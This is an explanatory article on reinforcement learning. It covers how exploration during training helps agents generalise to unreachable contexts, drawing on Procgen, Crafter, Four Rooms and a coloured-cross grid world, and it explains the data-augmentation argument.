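# How exploration during training improves generalisation to states the agent can never visit

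## Contexts, reachable states and what unreachable generalisation asks of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives rewards, and over time shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. A well-known weakness of the method is that an agent that masters the mazes or game levels it trained on often fails on new ones, even when a person would barely notice the difference. One remedy is to have the agent spend part of its training in situations it has no need to visit. Surprisingly, agents trained this way tend to do better in new surroundings, including ones they could not have reached during training.

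### States, rewards and values

At each moment, a house-cleaning robot is in some state, which includes where it and the furniture are and which patches of floor are dirty. The robot picks an action, such as rolling forward or turning left. The action changes the state and yields a reward, which is a number, say 1 for a patch cleaned and 0 otherwise. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end point.

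Formally, this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a transition function $T(s,a)$ that gives the probabilities of the next state, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its return is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards weighing less:

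$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

An optimal policy, $\pi^*$, has the highest possible return. Many algorithms look for it by estimating values. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and the agent follows $\pi$ only afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right], \qquad s' \sim T(s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(s')$$

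An agent that knew the Q-values of the optimal policy could act optimally without further learning, by taking the action with the largest Q-value in every state.

The formula relates each Q-value to the Q-values one step later, so the agent can learn from single steps. The agent adds the reward it has just received to its own discounted estimate for the next state, and trains its network to predict this sum, called the value target. This method is known as bootstrapping. It is efficient, but errors in the estimates carry over into the targets. For example, if the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the network estimates the next state's value as 0.5 when the true value is 1, the network trains on a target of 0.45 instead of 0.9.

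The estimate used in the target depends on the algorithm. *ε-BMC* (2020) compares two classic choices. SARSA uses $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent took next. Q-learning uses $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which takes the best action by current estimates, whether or not the agent took it. SARSA is therefore on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy that gathers the data and needs data from that policy. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about the best policy from data gathered by a different one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values if the policy gathering the data explores enough. This guarantee holds when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action, but it does not extend to neural networks, which use one set of weights for all states.

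The deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural version of Q-learning, uses this freedom. It stores past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The buffer usually has a fixed size and discards its oldest transitions first, so those from early in training are eventually deleted.

The agent also has to try actions whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. The simplest way is $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, where the agent picks an action at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows its current policy. With four actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the favoured action has probability 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. Practitioners commonly start with a high $\epsilon$ and lower it during training. A more directed method is to reward novelty with a count-based bonus, which adds $\beta / \sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the reward. Here $N(s,a)$ counts how often the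 agent has tried $a$ in $s$, and $\beta$ scales the bonus. At $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 for a count of one and 0.1 for a count of a hundred. The count can cover all of training or reset each episode.

### From one environment to many

All of this concerns a single environment, in which the agent both trains and is tested. To discuss new environments, we need a way to describe a collection of them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) builds on earlier work to define a contextual Markov decision process (CMDP), a family of decision problems that differ only in their context. Each state $s = (s', c)$ consists of an underlying state $s'$, which changes from step to step, and a context $c$, which stays fixed throughout an episode. The context can in principle affect the rewards, the transitions, the starting state and what the agent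 observes, but not the set of actions.

Procgen, for example, is a suite of video games that generate their levels from a numerical seed. Each game is a CMDP and the seed is the context. If an agent recommends medical treatments, the patient is the context, since patients react differently to the same drug.

In zero-shot policy transfer, an agent trains only on a fixed set of contexts $C^{train}$ and is scored by its expected return over a set of test contexts $C^{test}$, with no further learning. In Procgen, agents usually train for 25 million steps on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range of levels. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is training return minus test return. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

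The most relevant work on exploration also assumes that training and test contexts come from the same distribution. This excludes a robot that trains in simulated houses and then has to clean a real one. Under this assumption, new contexts are of the same kind as the training contexts, and they are hard because the agent has seen so few of that kind.

### Why a context is only a starting state

A context may alter almost everything about a problem, which makes CMDPs awkward to reason about. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, get rid of most of the awkwardness with one condition. They ask that the agent's observation, $\phi(s)$, contain everything that affects rewards and transitions:

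$$R(s,a) = R(\phi(s),a) \quad \text{and} \quad T(s,a) = T(\phi(s),a) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

If the robot sees a complete floor plan of the house, marked with its own position and every piece of furniture, its first observation contains everything it needs to know about the couch. The couch's position is part of the context that matters because it affects where the robot can drive. The couch does not move during an episode, so later observations add nothing about it.

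We can treat the observations themselves as the states, $\hat{s} = \phi(s)$. Two situations with the same floor plan behave in the same way, so all houses can share one reward function and one transition function, forming a single large MDP. The context then determines only where an episode begins, which Weltevrede and colleagues write out in the paper's appendix. Each training episode draws one of the $n$ training contexts, all equally likely, and then a starting state from that context. The probability of starting in a given state is therefore the average of its probabilities under the $n$ contexts. Generalising to new contexts means acting well from starting states that these draws never produce.

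Treating the differences between houses as part of the state, rather than as part of the problem's rules, gives a single map of which states lead to which. This does not make the task easier, because a floor plan with the couch in a new place is still new to the agent, which has to work out a new route.

The condition is also weaker than it may look, because it allows observations to include irrelevant details. The colour of the walls has no effect on cleaning, but if the floor plan shows it, the same house in blue and in green gives two different states. An earlier version of the work also required contexts that behave alike to look alike, which would have excluded this case. The case matters because an agent that reacts to wall colour shows the kind of failure in question.

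The reduction fails as it stands when the observation leaves out relevant information. For example, a robot with only a forward camera can't see the couch in the next room, so it would have to act on its whole history of observations and actions. Histories would then take the place of states. The 2026 paper argues informally that the same reasoning should still apply, but doesn't work out the details.

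### Reachable and unreachable

With contexts reduced to starting states, let $S_0^{train}$ be the set of starting states in training. A state is reachable if some policy would meet it with non-zero probability in the training contexts. Put in terms of actions, the reachable set is

$$S_r = \{\, s : \text{some sequence of actions from some } s_0 \in S_0^{train} \text{ leads to } s \text{ with probability} > 0 \,\}$$

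The reachable set $S_r$ includes the training starting states, because the empty action sequence leads to them. If the states are continuous, "leads to $s$" becomes "gets arbitrarily close to $s$". All other states are unreachable. A context is reachable if its starting state is, and unreachable otherwise. A test on reachable contexts has $S_0^{test} \subseteq S_r$, and a test on unreachable ones has $S_0^{test} \cap S_r = \emptyset$. A test set can contain both kinds, and its average score then mixes two quite different problems.

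The cleaning robot example comes from Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on more Reachable Tasks for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier version just mentioned. Suppose the robot always started from its dock in training, and the owner then switches it on in a far corner of the spare room. This context is reachable because the robot could have driven to that corner during training, even if it never did. If the owner instead moves the furniture and blocks a usual route, the context is unreachable, because the robot could not have produced the new arrangement by driving around.

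That last step assumes the robot can't push furniture. If it could, it might have moved the couch to the new place itself, and the rearranged room would count as reachable. Reachability depends on what the agent's actions can bring about, not on how similar the states look. The spare room may be reachable from the hallway even if it looks nothing like it, while a room with the couch twenty centimetres further left is an unreachable context even though it looks almost the same.

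The environment and the training contexts determine which states are reachable, regardless of what the agent does during training. Coverage is the share of these reachable states that the agent trains on. Exploration can increase coverage, but it can't add states to the reachable set.

The distinction between the two cases also assumes that an episode that begins in an unreachable state never enters a reachable one. This holds if the agent can always return to where it came from. If it could move from an unreachable state to a reachable one, it could also go back, so the first state would have been reachable. The assumption fails where actions are irreversible. Suppose the owner leaves a cardboard box of an unfamiliar kind in the hallway, and the robot flattens it. The house may then be just as it was in training, so the robot can use what it knows about reachable states for the rest of the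 episode. Weltevrede and colleagues exclude such environments.

### What full coverage guarantees

When an agent trains and operates in the same environment, it needs to act well only in the states its best policy visits, because acting optimally there is enough to get the maximum return. Once the agent has found such a policy, learning more about other states is wasted effort. With a neural network it may also do harm, since it takes up capacity that could be used for the important states. The usual advice is therefore to explore just enough to find a good policy and then stop.

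With new contexts the advice no longer holds, because the states that matter are now those the best policy passes through in the test contexts, and the agent doesn't know which those are. If the test contexts are reachable, the agent can safely aim for a policy that is optimal in every reachable state, because that policy is also optimal in every reachable context. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from the fact that no action leads out of the reachable set. If some actions lead from a training start to $s$ with non-zero probability, and a further action leads from $s$ to $s'$ with non-zero probability, then taking them in sequence can lead from the training start to $s'$, so $s'$ is reachable too. A test episode that starts in a reachable state therefore stays in reachable states, where the policy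 is optimal.

A robot trained only on the direct routes from the dock may get lost if it starts in the spare room, but one that has learned the best action from every spot in the house can start there without difficulty. The extra learning that seemed wasteful in the single-environment view now protects the robot against unfamiliar starting points.

But a policy can meet this guarantee with very little intelligence. In an invented example, a robot must find its dock in a flat with 100 free floor tiles and one fixed arrangement of furniture. A 100-row table listing the best action for each tile meets the condition in full. It will steer the robot home from any tile, though it doesn't represent walls or directions, and nothing in one row bears on any other. Weltevrede and colleagues concede that "generalisation" is hardly the word for this, since a policy that completely overfits to the reachable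 states would score perfectly.

The guarantee is also an ideal, because a network in a large environment will seldom be exactly optimal everywhere. The 2023 paper claims only that training on more of the reachable set is likely to help in that case. This is hard to dispute, since a robot that has learned more of the flat should fail from fewer starting points.

### Where the guarantee stops

Moving one armchair in the small flat makes the lookup table useless, because every state now includes the armchair's new position and the table has no rows for those states.

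This problem is not specific to tables. Suppose we take a policy that is optimal in every reachable state and change it only in unreachable states, so that it does the worst possible thing there. The new policy is still optimal in every reachable state, so its return is unchanged in training and in any reachable test context, but it fails completely in unreachable contexts. An agent can therefore cover every reachable state, learn perfectly, and still get any result in unreachable contexts. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) states that performance there "can be arbitrarily bad". Since both policies get the same training return, something else has to favour the good one.

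Kirk and colleagues reach much the same conclusion for CMDPs in general. It is easy to construct families in which the training contexts contain no information about the test contexts, so generalisation requires a further assumption about how contexts resemble each other. The assumption here is that a neural network, unlike a table, gives related outputs for related inputs. If the network has learned the right features, such as free floor and the direction of the dock, it may cope with an armchair in a new place. Otherwise it will fail, and its training return may not reveal the problem beforehand.

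*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a further difficulty with a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can read a map at the entrance, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows of the habitats, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map without error, so map-reading is optimal there. In a new zoo it may misread the map. Unless it reads at least 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, but training for the highest return teaches it to rely on the map.

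In one experiment, an agent sees a picture and must guess its label, with a penalty for each wrong guess, until it guesses right. A DQN agent learned to stick to one label for each picture, so when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every step. Two variants matched its training performance and did better on new pictures. One switched to random guesses after a mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination.

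Guesses never change the picture, so the only reachable states in this problem are the training pictures. The agent had nothing further to explore, yet its learned policy still generalised worse than it could have. At least in this case, full coverage is not enough, and optimal behaviour in training may not even be the right goal. The case is extreme, because in most environments of interest a good policy passes through only a small part of the reachable states, and the agent can choose how much of the full set to learn.

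Two studies from 2023 found that agents which explore and train on more reachable states off the best route do better on unreachable contexts too. Weltevrede and colleagues noted a year later that neither study had explained why. The reason isn't clear, because these extra states have no bearing on the training return and, by assumption, never appear in the test.

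## The first evidence, from Procgen and Crafter in 2023

Both studies started from the idea that exploration can teach an agent things that are useless in its training contexts but help in others. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around this idea and tested it on two large benchmarks. Weltevrede and colleagues, in their paper on diverse replay, ran controlled experiments in a small grid world. Researchers later accepted the findings but revised the explanations. By 2026, Weltevrede and colleagues attributed the gains to implicit data augmentation, in which exploration enlarges the training set without hand-designed changes to the observations. They added that this works less well when the value targets for the extra states are wrong.

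### Starting in a different corner

Jiang and colleagues began with an environment simple enough to need no neural network. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a 5×5 grid. In training, it always starts in the top-left corner, and the goal is in the top-right corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.04. The best route takes four moves along the top row, for a return of 1.88. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner, eight moves from the goal.

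The agent uses Q-learning and keeps its 100 Q-values (25 cells times four actions) in a table. A table has no features that could carry over from one cell to another, so the agent does well in the test only if it learned good values for the cells on its path.

The experiment compares two ways of exploring. One is $\epsilon$-greedy. The other is an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which favours actions the agent has seldom tried:

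$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[ Q(s,a') + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a')}} \right]$$

Here $t$ counts all steps so far, $N$ is the same count as in the count-based bonus, and $c$ sets the strength of exploration. The bonus affects only the choice of action, not the reward. Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each method, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting. With the best settings, both agents quickly learned the optimal route from the training corner. From the test corner, the UCB agent reliably found an optimal route, while the $\epsilon$-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely between runs.

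The best $\epsilon$ was 0.9, the highest value in the experiment. An agent with this setting moves almost at random, so it almost certainly reached the lower rows in 1,000 episodes, but it probably visited them too rarely to learn accurate values. Q-learning passes the value of the goal back one cell at a time, and the learning rate here shrinks during training, so cells far from the goal need many visits before their values are right. The best UCB agent had $c = 45$. After 40,000 steps, an action it had taken 400 times in some cell would still carry a bonus of about 7, although no return can exceed 2. This agent therefore chose its actions almost evenly and gave little weight to reward.

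Factors other than exploration also matter here. Jiang and colleagues tested a policy gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, and Sarsa(λ). Both explore crudely but learn from a whole episode at once, so information about the goal reaches distant cells sooner. Both beat $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learning in the test, though neither matched UCB.

A known bound for tabular Q-learning points the same way. Let $\mu_{min}$ be the share of time that the data-gathering policy spends on the state-action pair it visits least. To bring every Q-value within $\delta$ of its optimal value with high probability, the agent needs a number of steps on the order of

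$$\frac{1}{\mu_{min}(1-\gamma)^5\delta^2} + \frac{t_{mix}}{\mu_{min}(1-\gamma)}$$

where $t_{mix}$ measures how long the starting state goes on influencing the data, and the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. All else equal, a policy that visits its rarest pair once in 10,000 steps needs ten times as much data as one that visits it once in 1,000. Values near the training start settle earlier because every episode restarts there. An agent can therefore look perfect in training while many of its other values are still wrong.

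By the previous section's definitions, the test corner is a reachable context, since the agent could have walked there from the training start in four moves. The cells between the corner and the goal are reachable too. A second experiment keeps the start fixed and adds wind at test time that blows the agent two cells off course with probability 0.4. The results were similar, and the wind also carries the agent only into cells it could have reached in training. These experiments show that thorough exploration helps an agent start from, or recover from, places it could have practised in.

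### Exploration via Distributional Ensemble

Counting visits works on a grid with 25 cells, but in a video game the agent rarely sees the same screen twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), replaces the counts with an estimate of the network's uncertainty about each action.

The estimate must separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and can't. Having many contexts creates a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two game levels look identical at first, but only one contains a reward worth 10. An agent that can't tell which level it is in will always face a return of either 0 or 10. If it explored wherever the return was uncertain, it would keep coming back to the opening screen and learn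 nothing.

EDE builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns for each action. QR-DQN represents this distribution with $N$ numbers called quantiles, each covering an equal share of the probability, and their mean is the Q-value. EDE adds an ensemble of $M$ output heads, which share the layers that process the image but start from different random weights and train on different random samples from the replay buffer. At each update, only one randomly chosen head also adjusts the shared layers, because otherwise those layers would change much faster than the heads.

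Let $\theta_{ij}$ be quantile $j$ as predicted by head $i$, and $\bar\theta_j$ its mean over the heads. Then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{epi} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{ale} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar\theta_j - Q)^2$$

The epistemic part measures how much the heads disagree about the same quantile. The aleatoric part measures how widely the average prediction spreads.

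With two heads and two quantiles, two actions can have the same Q-value of 5 but different kinds of uncertainty. If both heads predict returns of 0 and 10 for the first action, they agree, so the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 25. If one head predicts 4 and 4 for the second action while the other predicts 6 and 6, the epistemic variance is 1 and the aleatoric variance is 0. EDE picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\hat\sigma_{epi}(s,a)$, where $\varphi$ sets the strength of exploration, so only the second action gets an exploration bonus.

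Disagreement between the heads fades once they have seen enough of the training contexts, and the agent then mostly repeats its best routes. The network can then lose what it learned about states it no longer trains on. On Procgen, the replay buffer holds one million of the 25 million transitions, so by the end of training it contains only the last 4% of the agent's experience.

To keep the data varied, EDE runs $K$ copies of the agent in parallel, each with its own fixed exploration strength. This is temporally equalised exploration (TEE). With the collectors numbered from $k = 0$ to $K-1$, collector $k$ uses the coefficient

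$$\varphi\,\lambda^{\,1+\frac{k}{K-1}\alpha}$$

in place of $\varphi$. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues used 64 collectors with $\varphi = 30$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 7$. The coefficients then run from 18 for the most exploratory collector down to about 0.5 for the least, with those in the middle near 3. All collectors share the same network weights and contribute to the same buffer, so at any point in training some of the new data come from agents that favour uncertain actions and some from agents that mostly follow the best known policy. The second group's data are what a standard agent would train on, and the first group's data supply the detours.

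EDE needs an off-policy algorithm because the collectors follow different policies. With five heads, it took about 2.5 times as long per step as QR-DQN, although three heads scored about as well as five in a smaller trial with one run per game.

### Scores on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on all 16 Procgen games, with the usual 200 training levels and five random seeds. They compared it with QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based method on Procgen; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy directly using data newly collected by that policy; and IDAAC, a PPO-based method that had the best results at the time.

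EDE's median normalised test score was almost three times QR-DQN's. Its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was more than twice QR-DQN's. EDE also clearly beat PPO and IDAAC on both measures. Its ordinary mean only matched IDAAC's, which suggests that very low scores on a few games pulled it down.

The individual games bear this out. Jiang and colleagues list eight methods, and EDE has the highest test score in four games (bigfish, starpilot, caveflyer and dodgeball) but scores below PPO in eight. Its settings came from a search on bigfish alone, whereas IDAAC had settings tuned for each game, so the comparison with IDAAC is somewhat unfair to EDE outside bigfish. Six games show how varied the picture is:

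| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | EDE, training | EDE, test | IDAAC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 18.5 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

In miner, EDE barely learned the training levels. Jiang and colleagues group miner with chaser, maze and heist as games that need long-range planning, on which value-based methods still trail far behind. Heist is more troubling because EDE matched PPO in training but did worse on new levels. In climber, EDE's much better training score brought almost no gain on the test levels.

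Even the successes are hard to interpret. In bigfish, EDE's test score is six times PPO's, but its training score is also three times as high, and the gap between training and test scores is nearly the same (5.4 points against 5.5). Exploration may simply have helped EDE learn the training levels, and an agent that plays those levels better will often play new ones better too. Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility. Among the seven published PPO-based algorithms they compared, those with higher training scores also had higher test scores in many of the games. They point out that both explanations can be true. The Procgen scores alone can't show how much of the gain comes from states that were irrelevant to the training return.

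### Which kinds of exploration helped

The choice of what to explore made a large difference. Adding an ensemble-based exploration bonus to DQN lowered its test scores, as did using bootstrapped DQN, another exploration method that works well on single Atari games. Neither method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Adding the same bonus to QR-DQN, restricted to the epistemic part, improved on QR-DQN alone. In a direct comparison, including the aleatoric part significantly lowered both training and test scores. An agent can therefore explore a lot and still generalise worse if it spends its time on states that are unpredictable by nature.

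QR-DQN with the epistemic bonus did better than QR-DQN with TEE and simple random exploration, but the full method, which combines the bonus with TEE, did better than either. This is the paper's best evidence that varied data throughout training matter separately from a good exploration bonus. Later work on unreachable contexts studied this part of EDE on its own. The results hardly changed with the values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

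Jiang and colleagues also checked whether value-based methods just learn slowly. On a single level from each of ten games, DQN learned about as fast as PPO, and usually slightly faster. The weakness appears only with many levels. Telling the network which level it was in did not improve its training score, so confusion between levels doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### Crafter

Crafter is an open-world survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Its score combines an agent's success at many skills into one percentage. EDE scored 11.7% after a million steps, averaged over ten runs. Rainbow, the value-based agent it builds on, scored 4.3%, PPO scored 4.6% and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0%. A specialised network with about a hundred times as many parameters reached 12.1%.

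These numbers are impressive, but they are only loosely relevant to unreachable contexts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no separate set of test worlds, because the supply of training worlds is practically endless. An agent still has to carry knowledge from one world to the next to learn quickly, and EDE helped with that. This version of EDE ran in a single environment, without parallel collectors, so it did not use TEE. It chose actions by Thompson sampling, which draws a random Q-value for each action from a range set by the epistemic uncertainty and picks the action with the highest value. Jiang and colleagues credit most of the gain over Rainbow to exploration, although they also changed how the network represents returns, doubled the batch size and replaced the rule for sampling from the buffer.

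### Varying the replay buffer in Four Rooms

Weltevrede and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing the amount of exploration without changing the training score. They used a small version of Four Rooms, a grid world with four 3×3 rooms joined by doorways. The agent sees the whole grid, can turn left, turn right or move forward, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A context consists of the agent's starting position and direction, the position of the goal, and the positions of the doorways. The agent cannot move the goal or the doorways, so two states are reachable from each other only if the goal and doorways are in the same positions in both.

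The researchers trained DQN agents on 40 contexts for 500,000 steps, with 100 seeds per condition. The probability of taking a random action, $\epsilon$, fell linearly from 1 to 0.01. The five conditions differed only in how long this decay took, from 50,000 steps to all 500,000. About 6% of all actions were random under the fastest schedule and about half under the slowest. The replay buffer was large enough to keep every transition, so data from early exploration remained available throughout training.

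Training scores were almost the same in all five conditions. The share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally rose steadily with exploration, as expected from the argument for reachable contexts. The agents then faced two sets of 40 new contexts. The first set kept the goals and doorways from training and changed only the agent's starting position and direction, so every context was reachable. The second set used the same contexts but with a doorway arrangement that never occurred in training, which made every context unreachable. More exploration improved the scores on both sets.

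The result for unreachable contexts is the important one because better training performance can't explain it. The two test sets also match in everything except the doorways. However, the unreachable contexts differ from the training contexts in the agent's position as well as in the doorways, so the gain may come partly from coping better with unfamiliar positions in general and partly from coping better with unfamiliar doorways. Both would still be gains in states the agent could not have reached during training, whatever it did.

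A further experiment changed how the agent sampled from its buffer. Normally, a state-action pair that appears 900 times in the buffer is 900 times as likely to be sampled as one that appears once. Weltevrede and colleagues instead gave every distinct pair the same chance, and trained for a million steps, with exploration fading out halfway. With ordinary sampling, test scores began to fall after the halfway point, as data from repeated good routes crowded out the rest. With equal sampling, test scores kept rising and ended up higher on both test sets, though the training score was slightly lower. This suggests that the agent needs to keep training on varied data as well as collect it.

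### What the frozen layers retain

Weltevrede and colleagues then asked which part of the network was responsible. The network has three convolutional layers, which process the image, followed by fully connected layers. They took agents trained with the least and the most exploration, and froze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. They replaced the remaining layers with a single new linear layer, which they trained only on data from optimal routes in the training contexts and up to 4,000 fresh steps without deliberate exploration.

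The rebuilt agents soon recovered their old training scores and, more surprisingly, their old test scores. Agents from the high-exploration condition again generalised better, although their new layer had seen only narrow data. When the researchers froze only the convolutional layers and retrained the rest, the agents didn't recover in the same way. The difference therefore seems to lie in the latent representation, meaning the features that the first fully connected layer computes. Varied data had apparently produced features that also work with new doorways.

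That result seems to conflict with the corner-start grid, where exploration helped an agent with no learned features, but the two experiments test different things. Every test state in the grid was reachable, so exploration could help just by improving the agent's values for those states. Network size also mattered. When the Four Rooms experiment was repeated with a smaller network, all agents generalised better and exploration helped somewhat less. Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that the smaller network overfits less, leaving less for exploration to correct.

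### Gains that the arguments do not cover

Jiang and colleagues did not distinguish between reachable and unreachable contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues later classed all Procgen test levels as unreachable because the range of possible levels is so large and varied. If they are right, EDE's gains on Procgen were on unreachable contexts, as were the results with new doorways in Four Rooms.

Neither paper's theory covers states the agent can never reach. The Q-learning bound depends on how often the agent visits its rarest state-action pair. If it can never visit a pair, that frequency is zero and the bound is infinite, however much the agent explores in the training contexts. The guarantee in the diverse replay paper also applies only to reachable states. For unreachable states, Weltevrede and colleagues expected varied data to lead a network to more general features, and their frozen-layer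 experiment supports this. They left the question of why this happens to future work.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to explaining why exploration helps with a simplified version of bigfish, where the agent is a fish that must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. In training, swimming up is the quickest way to a reward, and a longer route leads down and to the right. In the test, swimming up kills the agent, but after one step the agent reaches a state that is also on the longer training route. An agent that explored this route will have learned to turn right there. The example depends on the test passing through a state the agent could have visited in training, and the later definition of unreachable generalisation excludes such states.

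They also give a reason exploration could help that doesn't depend on shared states. On the quick route, "swim up" and "avoid the big fish" lead to the same actions, so the training data fit both rules equally well. If an agent has run into the big fish from every direction, its data fit only "avoid the big fish", which also works on a screen it has never seen.

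## A small grid world that shows the data augmentation argument

In the bigfish example, two rules fit the same training data, but only one works on a new screen. A video game has too many states to list, so it is hard to say how strongly an agent's data favour one rule over the other. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore designed an environment small enough to work through by hand, which they introduced in *Explore-Go* and kept in both later versions of the work. The misleading feature in this environment is the background colour.

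### The coloured cross

The agent moves up, down, left or right on a cross-shaped board in a 5×5 grid, with the goal in the centre. Assuming the arms reach the edge of the grid, each has two cells, an inner cell next to the goal and a tip. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves earn 0, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The episode times out after 20 steps. Shortcuts join the tips of neighbouring arms. For example, moving right from the northern tip takes the agent to the eastern one.

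There are four training contexts. In the first, the background is blue and the agent starts at the northern tip. In the other three, the background is green, red or magenta, and the agent starts at one of the other tips. The test contexts have the same four starting positions on a white background. The agent sees the whole board as a small image, with itself in dark red and the goal in dark green. Since no action changes the background, every white state is unreachable during training.

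The best action is always to head for the centre, which means down from the northern arm, left from the eastern, right from the western and up from the southern. The shortcuts never make the route shorter, because every tip is two moves from the goal. But they are the only way into another arm, because reaching the goal ends the episode. Without them, an agent that started in the northern arm could reach only the two states on its best route, so exploring would not take it to any new ones.

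### Counting the states

In each of the four contexts, the best route passes through two states before the goal, so the best routes cover eight states in total. An exploring agent can reach all eight cells around the centre in each of the four colours, which makes 32 reachable states, not counting the goal. The table below sorts these states by colour and best action. Each entry gives the number of states on the best routes out of all reachable states with that colour and best action. The table pairs green with the eastern arm, red with the western and magenta with the southern, but any other pairing gives the same counts.

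| Background | Down | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Green | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Red | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Magenta | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

On the best routes, colour predicts the action perfectly. A rule such as "blue means down, green means left", which ignores where the agent is, gets all eight states right. Over the full set it gets 8 of 32 right, or 25%, which is no better than always moving in the same direction. The mutual information between colour and best action, which measures how much one tells us about the other, is

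$$I = \sum_{c,a} p(c,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,a)}{p(c)\,p(a)}$$

If we count each state once, this comes to $4 \times \tfrac14 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits on the best routes, the maximum for a choice between four equally common actions, and 0 bits over the full set.

In real training data, some states appear more often than others. If a share $q$ of the data comes from the best routes and the rest is spread evenly over all 32 states, the colour rule is right in $q + (1-q)/4$ of cases, which is 92.5% at $q = 0.9$. A little exploration therefore weakens the correlation only a little, but to fit all of its data, a network must also get the rare states right, and colour doesn't help with those.

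Position predicts the best action perfectly in both sets, and the eight best-route states include every cell of the cross exactly once. A network that ignored colour from the outset could therefore learn the whole solution from these eight. It would learn nothing more from the other 24, which add only new combinations of position and colour. In the corner-start grid of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, the extra cells had values that the agent would need in the test.

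The correlation also affects only the choice of action. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the optimal value is 0.9 at a tip and 1 in an inner cell, whatever the colour. So on the best routes, colour can help a network pick actions but not predict the values of states.

### The argument step by step

Weltevrede and colleagues regard the 24 extra states as a form of data augmentation. Their argument has four premises:

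1. On the best routes, some irrelevant feature predicts the right action, so a network can fit the data by relying on it.
2. Other reachable states pair the same right action with other values of that feature. If the agent trains on them with correct targets, they act as transformed copies of the states on the best routes.
3. With the copies included, the feature no longer predicts the action. A network that relies on it makes mistakes in training, and learning pushes it towards features that still work.
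4. A network that gives the feature little weight is less affected by a value it has never seen, so it is more likely to act well in an unreachable context.

A programmer could copy the blue image with the agent at the northern tip, repaint the background green, red and magenta, and keep the label "down". Exploration produces the same three images without repainting, when agents that start on the other colours wander to the northern tip. The programmer has to know beforehand that colour doesn't matter, whereas the exploring agent can learn from the rewards that down is right in each colour.

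Premise 1 depends partly on the agent's own behaviour. The designers paired each colour with a starting arm, but this pairing dominates the data only while the agent follows its best routes. Other researchers call this effect policy confounding.

Premises 2 and 3 explain why exploration improves generalisation. The label "data augmentation" adds little to that explanation, because Weltevrede and colleagues define it in a footnote as any approach that artificially enlarges the training set in order to improve generalisation. By that definition, any exploration that improves generalisation counts as data augmentation.

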